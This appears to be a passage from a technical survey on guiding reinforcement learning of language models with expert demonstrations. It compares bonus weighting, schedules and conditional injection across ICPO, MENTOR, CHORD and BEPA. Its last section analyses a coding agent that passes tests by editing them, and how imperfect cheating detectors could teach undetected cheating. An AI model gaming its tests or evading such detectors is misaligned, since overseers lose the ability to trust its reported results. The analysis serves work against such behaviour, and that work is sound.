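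The bonus did better on the general tests, raising the average on all three models. Huang and colleagues had predicted this because they thought steering the policy towards expert-like answers would make its reasoning more coherent. But the gain came mainly from a different test on each model. On Qwen3-1.7B it came entirely from GPQA-Diamond, where the policy answered about 17 more of the 198 questions correctly, while its other two scores fell slightly. On Qwen3-8B almost all of it came from MMLU-Pro, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of it came from ARC-C. A general improvement in reasoning should have produced a more consistent pattern.

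The results for repeated attempts are also mixed. With 32 attempts per problem, the bonus lowered the share of mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved at least once from 74.6% to 70.5%, but raised Qwen3-8B's share from 80.9% to 82.0%. Most of the drop comes from six problems in AIME 2025.

The comparison with GRPO also slightly favors both variants, because ICPO samples nine answers per problem and GRPO samples eight. GRPO with 16 answers reached 50.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and 64.3% on Qwen3-8B. Against that stronger baseline, ICPO leads in mathematics by 1.8 points on the 1.7B model and 1.4 on the 8B model, and ICPO† leads by 0.7 points on both.

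The bonus made the policy imitate the worked examples more strongly. Compared with GRPO, ICPO shifted perplexity on MATH-500 towards the style of the worked examples, and ICPO† shifted it further. Late in its answers, the ICPO† policy also wrote a larger share of tokens that the original model would have ranked below its top three than the other policies did. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a bonus adds an imitation loss. Stronger imitation did not consistently raise accuracy in these experiments.

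Huang and colleagues report no runs with other values of $\alpha$ or other schedules. A bonus of 0.1 might have worked better than 1, and stopping the bonus at step 100 might have worked better than keeping it for all 400 steps.

### Weighting the advantage

The effect of size and decay is clearer for an implicit bonus that Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, apply to the advantage. In their method, MENTOR, the policy and a stronger expert model write an answer together. They draw each token from a mixture of the two models' distributions:

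$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = (1 - w_t)\,\pi_\theta + w_t\,\pi^*, \qquad w_t = \min\!\big(1,\, H_t/\gamma_{95}\big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's distribution, $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that position and $\gamma_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of these entropies in the batch. Tokens are sampled from the expert alone where the policy's entropy is highest, and mostly from the policy where its entropy is near zero. Each problem gets four of these guided answers alongside the policy's ordinary rollouts.

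MENTOR standardises the ordinary rollouts among themselves, so the guided answers cannot lower their advantages. A guided answer with reward $r$ gets

$$A = \alpha\,\frac{\max\!\big(0,\; r - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{own}})\big)}{R_{\text{range}}},$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ are the rewards of the ordinary rollouts and $R_{\text{range}}$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Guided answers that score below the policy's average have no effect. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct guided answer gets an advantage of $\alpha$ if every ordinary rollout fails and zero if they all succeed.

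The weight $\alpha$ favors guided answers less than it appears to. If a share $q$ of the ordinary rollouts succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, while a correct guided answer gets $\alpha(1-q)$, which is $\alpha\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ times as much. When $\alpha$ is 1, this ratio is at most one half. MENTOR therefore relies on guided answers only when the policy cannot succeed alone, and discounts them otherwise.

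Jiang and colleagues tested four settings on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 120 steps.

| Weight $\alpha$ | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 76.8% | 14.2% |
| 1, constant | 78.2% | 13.9% |
| 0.5, constant | 80.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 falling to 0 | 81.4% | 18.3% |

The paper concludes that MENTOR beats GRPO at every setting, but with a constant weight of 1, MENTOR scored slightly lower than GRPO on AIME 2024. Halving the constant weight improved scores on both tests, which suggests that 1 was too high to keep throughout training. The decaying weight averages 0.5 over its 120 steps, the same as the better constant, so its extra gain comes from timing. It gives the expert more influence at the start and none after step 120, and the experiment does not show which of these matters. The margins are also modest, since one point on MATH is five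 problems and 2.2 points on AIME 2024 is less than one problem per attempt at the 30-problem test.

The position of the expert's tokens mattered at least as much as their weight. MATH accuracy was 77.6% when the expert chose the tokens at a random fifth of positions, and 77.0%, barely above GRPO, when it chose them wherever the policy's own token was improbable. The entropy rule reached 81.4%. A bonus on a whole answer cannot target particular token positions in this way.

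MENTOR's policy also adopted less of the expert's style than policies trained with LUFFY. The LUFFY policies used the expert's filler, such as "okay" and "wait", while MENTOR's policy mainly adopted words such as "verify" and "check". The MENTOR policy's answers grew longer early in training, then shortened as $\alpha$ fell. A decaying weight may therefore let the policy drop habits that don't increase its reward. However, MENTOR requires more computation, taking 627 seconds per training step compared with 244 for GRPO.

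For the Qwen models, a few wrong guided answers could get a positive advantage of up to 0.1, because a tenth of the reward is for using the right format. A wrong guided answer in the right format can score above the average of badly formatted failures. Jiang and colleagues argue that a wrong guided answer always gets zero advantage, which is true if the reward is only 0 or 1 but not when it includes this format reward.

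### Weighting an imitation loss

An explicit bonus adds an imitation loss to the update, so experiments that vary such a loss directly are informative about size. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, train on the combined loss

$$(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The imitation part of CHORD uses 5,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations, and the reinforcement-learning part uses a separate set of 20,000 problems. A demonstration therefore never corrects a failed rollout on the same problem. It also never enters a GRPO group, so normalisation cannot cancel its weight.

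In CHORD-μ, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there, so imitation starts with nine times the weight of reinforcement learning and ends with about a nineteenth. In training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this schedule led to higher reward than any constant value. Constant values of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and 0.02 did not clearly improve on it.

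Surprisingly, a constant weight of 0.1 did harm, while a schedule that starts at 0.9 and never reaches zero did well. Zhang and colleagues explain that a constant weight pulls the policy towards two different ways of reasoning throughout training. A high starting weight resolves this conflict by making the policy resemble the expert first. Answer lengths support that account. On mathematics problems, the original model's answers averaged 659 tokens, the expert's 6,132 and CHORD-μ's 6,081. The policy adopted the expert's habits almost completely, so the small remaining weight on demonstrations then caused little conflict.

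This makes CHORD's schedule a limited guide for a developer who wants to correct particular mistakes without changing the policy's style. It also explains why a constant weight of 0.5 helped in MENTOR but did harm in CHORD. MENTOR's guided answers stay close to the policy's own text and lose their influence on problems the policy already solves, but CHORD's imitation loss has neither safeguard.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per mathematics answer |
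|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 45.8% | 1,423 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 4,830 |
| LUFFY | 52.8% | 16.6% | 14.3% | 44.0% | – |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 43.3% | 6,081 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 56.2% | 2,444 |

CHORD-μ improved on GRPO in mathematics but scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge. The second version, CHORD-φ, avoids this loss. It keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the imitation loss on each token by

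$$\phi = p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. A constant $\mu$ of 0.1 did worse than GRPO without these token weights and much better with them. Zhang and colleagues report that a decaying schedule was then no longer essential. On a separate test of tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were much smaller: 77.1% for GRPO, 78.1% for CHORD-μ and 78.5% for CHORD-φ.

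Their comparison of both treatments in one set-up produced the two opposite entropy failures described earlier. Entropy rose sharply when the model imitated the expert without a ratio, and collapsed when the expert's probability was set to 1, which multiplies each token's loss by $p$. This supports the idea that the first treatment pushes too hard on unlikely tokens and the second mostly strengthens likely ones. They therefore weight tokens by $p(1-p)$, which is small for both very unlikely and very likely tokens.

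If $\phi$ acts as a fixed weight, the push on a token's logit is $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a probability of one third. For a token at 1%, the push is 0.0098, about an eighth of what LUFFY's shaping gives. For a token at 50%, it is 0.125, nearly twice LUFFY's. LUFFY strengthens the push on very unlikely tokens because they may carry new reasoning, whereas CHORD-φ suppresses it because they may disrupt what the policy already does well. The starting models may explain the difference. Yan and colleagues developed LUFFY mainly on models without instruction training, while CHORD starts from a model that already has a settled way of answering.

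### Injecting only after failure

MENTOR, CHORD-μ and ICPO† reduce the expert's influence according to the number of training steps, as DAPG does for robots. But a policy may master one problem early and never solve another. A developer can set a condition for each problem, such as injecting a sample only when every rollout on that problem has failed, instead of using one schedule for all of them.

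Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. If all eight rollouts for a task fail, a stored successful trajectory replaces one of them. Their method, BEPA, has no explicit bonus, and adding one would change nothing, because the replacement happens in exactly the groups where standardisation cancels a bonus.

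The condition also works as a decay schedule for each task, so the developer does not have to guess when the policy will be able to succeed without the stored trajectory. A policy that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task needs the trajectory 43% of the time, and one that succeeds in 30% needs it only 6% of the time.

BEPA's stored trajectories are based on those of Agent S2, a system in which several models share the planning and the actions. Agent S2's trajectories do not suit a single model, even after conversion to the right format, so BEPA has GPT-4o turn each of 115 successful ones into a short plan. The policy then attempts the task with that plan in its prompt. This produced 88 successful trajectories in the policy's own style. During training, whenever the policy solves a task without help, one of its new successes replaces the stored trajectory for that task.

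Wang and colleagues tested these steps on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 computer tasks, of which they used 128 for training:

| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% |
| Converted expert trajectories after total failure | 66.5% | 1.3% |
| Trajectories that the policy produced from plans | 69.2% | 5.1% |
| Refreshed trajectories | 71.7% | 7.5% |
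| BEPA, with both | 73.2% | 10.3% |

The condition alone did not prevent poor performance on held-out tasks. With converted expert trajectories, the policy did better on the training tasks than with GRPO but solved only about 3 of the 241 held-out tasks, compared with about 13 for GRPO and 25 for BEPA. One likely reason is that a policy that keeps failing a task trains on the same foreign text every time the task comes up, so it may memorise the sequence of actions without learning when to use them.

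LUFFY, which does not require total failure before injecting, gave almost the same result as conditional injection of expert trajectories. The two methods also use different importance ratios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the condition. Still, in this experiment, which text was injected mattered far more than when it was injected.

Token probabilities help to explain why. On 19 tasks that the original model had failed in five attempts, 58% of the tokens in the expert's trajectories had a probability below 20% under that model. Conversion reduced the share of these low-probability tokens to 32%, and having the policy act on a plan reduced it to 11%. This is below the 27% for the policy's ordinary rollouts, because a plan makes the policy unusually confident. Training on these plan-guided trajectories alone made entropy drop steeply. Refreshing them raised the share to 20%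 and brought the whole distribution of token probabilities much closer to that of ordinary rollouts.

Huang and colleagues tested the condition more directly with ICPO, again without a bonus. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems and injected helped answers in only some groups:

| Groups that receive helped answers | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 47.9% |
| Only those in which every rollout failed | 48.1% |
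| Only those with some successes and some failures | 49.2% |
| All | 49.8% |

Almost all the benefit of a single condition came from mixed groups, which BEPA's rule would not affect. This is partly because the problems were easy, so every rollout failed in only a few groups. ICPO's help is also weak. A worked example of an unrelated problem will seldom help a policy solve a problem it has just failed eight times, and ICPO discards helped answers that are wrong. A complete expert solution is always available, so it could help more when every rollout fails.

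ICPO's filter for wrong answers contributed about as much to accuracy as the choice of groups. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.6% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.8% to 65.0% on Qwen3-8B. A condition can also determine how much outside text to use. MOER uses the expert's full answer only when the opening is not enough.

An explicit bonus under standardisation needs a different condition from BEPA's. A developer should apply it only in mixed groups, where its size matters, and keep its size well below the number of wrong rollouts. ICPO† could do this with one extra check that withholds the bonus when the other seven rollouts all succeed.

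### Correcting behaviour that earns full reward

Developers may also inject corrections to change how a policy succeeds. A coding agent might pass its tests by editing them, and a grader that only runs the tests would still give it a reward of 1. An injected solution that passes the tests without editing them also gets 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it unless a bonus raises the correction's reward.

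A developer with a detector for cheating could instead penalise the rollouts it flags, by setting their reward to 0, or screen them out, by removing them from the group. The effects of both follow from GRPO's formula. Suppose all seven rollouts pass, four of them cheat, and the detector finds two of the four. The injected solution is honest, and the bonus is 1.

| Treatment | Injected solution | Own honest answers | Cheating, detected | Cheating, missed |
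|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Screening | 0 | 0 | removed | 0 |
| Screening and bonus | +2.24 | −0.45 | removed | −0.45 |
| Penalty | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Penalty and bonus | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 | +0.21 |

These are calculations. The experiments with ICPO† used mathematics problems with checkable answers for training, so they don't measure how well a bonus would work against cheating.

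Screening alone stops the policy from learning from detected cheating but does not train it to prefer honest answers. A penalty does, and with a perfect detector would need no bonus. With an imperfect detector, however, the penalty reinforces missed cheating as strongly as honest work, so it could teach the policy to cheat in ways the detector misses. Adding a bonus reduces the reinforcement of missed cheating from +0.58 to +0.21, but it also reduces the reinforcement of the policy's own honest answers by the same amount.

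The main advantage of using the bonus alone here is that it needs no detector. But it penalizes honest and dishonest rollouts equally, so the policy can learn honesty only by imitating the injected solution, including its style and any mistakes. After the policy stops cheating, the bonus continues to penalize its honest answers. The developer can't tell from the tests when the cheating has stopped, and would have to audit a sample of passing rollouts to know when to remove the bonus.
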